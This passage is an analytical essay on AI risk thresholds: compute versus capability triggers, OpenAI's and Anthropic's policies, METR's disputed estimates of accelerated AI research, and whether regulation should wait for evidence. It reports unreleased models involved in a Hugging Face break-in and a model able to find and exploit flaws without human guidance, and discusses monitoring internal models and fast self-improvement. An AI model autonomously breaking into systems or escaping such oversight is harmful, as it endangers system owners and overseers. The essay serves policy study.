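Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. But it is an imperfect guide to danger, much as tonnage was for nanomaterials. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a model below the threshold today may do what only models above it could a year ago. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine this.

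OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how late that decision can come. In July several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in already appeared to be at the Critical level. By 18 August OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a later model, Astra. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

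OpenAI was prudent to act on a danger it could not rule out, because waiting for proof would have raised *m*. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines these levels, as its models approached them. New experience can be a good reason to correct a threshold, but it is awkward when the company bound by it is also the one correcting it.

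### Why AI thresholds may trigger late

Fast progress, disputed tests and the use of unreleased models all raise *m*. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index doubled roughly every three months between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, the best score could double or quadruple between regular reports.

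Tests can also give conflicting results on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

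Companies also use powerful models internally before releasing them, so a test at release would miss any harm done earlier. The Hugging Face break-in involved unreleased models. Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Under the policy, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, regardless of how long its staff have already been using the model.

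*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises another threshold on similar grounds. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The critic objects that this limit is too high and that OpenAI never defined a generation. The second condition also cannot be met until rapid progress has lasted for months. The critic would instead halt development when models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This limit would be easier to check, but progress on one set of tasks may not reflect how dangerous the models are.

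### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic tried to deal with the delay by letting its threshold be met in advance. To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI. In its policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

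*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

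METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 times from the private version, very close to the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

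Allowing expectations to count makes a late response less likely, but it also makes the duty depend partly on a forecast, which can be too high or too low. Trigger rules were meant to avoid this problem. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts for future models because METR could not publish them. The company also had mixed incentives. News of rapid progress may attract investors, but it also makes regulation more likely, and a company can be sued for misleading statements in such a filing.

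Crossing the threshold also restricts Anthropic less than it once would have. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an earlier policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026. It now separates its own plans, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

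Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that the company had always been free to revise its commitments. Both points are reasonable, and both suggest that a voluntary trigger is least reliable when a company would lose the most by acting on it. In the worked example, the controls take effect as soon as the danger is detected. If a company detects the danger in time but does not apply strict enough controls, some of the harm still occurs, as it would with late detection.

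### Should rules wait for evidence?

People who want rules to wait for evidence point out that early rules often address the wrong danger. Nuclear regulators made this mistake before Three Mile Island, and the European Union wrote much of its AI Act before chatbots became popular. Mistaken rules also do harm, for example by delaying medicines or making a market too expensive for all but the largest companies to enter. Forecasts of AI have also failed repeatedly since 1958. The Trump administration has so far encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani.

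The opposing view is that waiting is unsafe when change is fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, argues this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic's threshold has already been crossed, and that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast.

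If this effect keeps growing as models improve, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and each step depends on an uncertain assumption. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about 12 times as fast, which fits the calculation, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. If METR's lower estimates are right, the effect on labour is far smaller. The possibility still poses a real problem for governments, which usually take years to pass a law and staff an agency. If AI could improve drastically in one year, evidence that persuaded everybody might come too late to use.

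Some developers now propose to reverse the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI writes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. Safety cases, which are also used in aviation and nuclear power, are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), proposing shared standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, but the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Until those details are specified, a company that wants to continue and a critic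 who wants it to stop could both claim to be following the standard.

The two sides agree more than they appear to, because the word "rules" covers measures with very different costs. Waiting for evidence makes sense before imposing an expensive restriction whose value depends on a disputed forecast, but much less sense before requiring reports, investigating incidents and paying for independent tests, since these produce the evidence.

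The hardest disagreement is over irreversible harms. If the loss in the worked example were 10,000, strict controls would be better than doing nothing whenever the probability of harm exceeded one in 1,000. People who fear human extinction would assume a larger loss and could then justify almost any restriction with a very small probability, while their opponents could avoid it by choosing an even smaller one. The AEC had the same problem with reactor accidents, because its operating record was too short to show how likely a catastrophe was.
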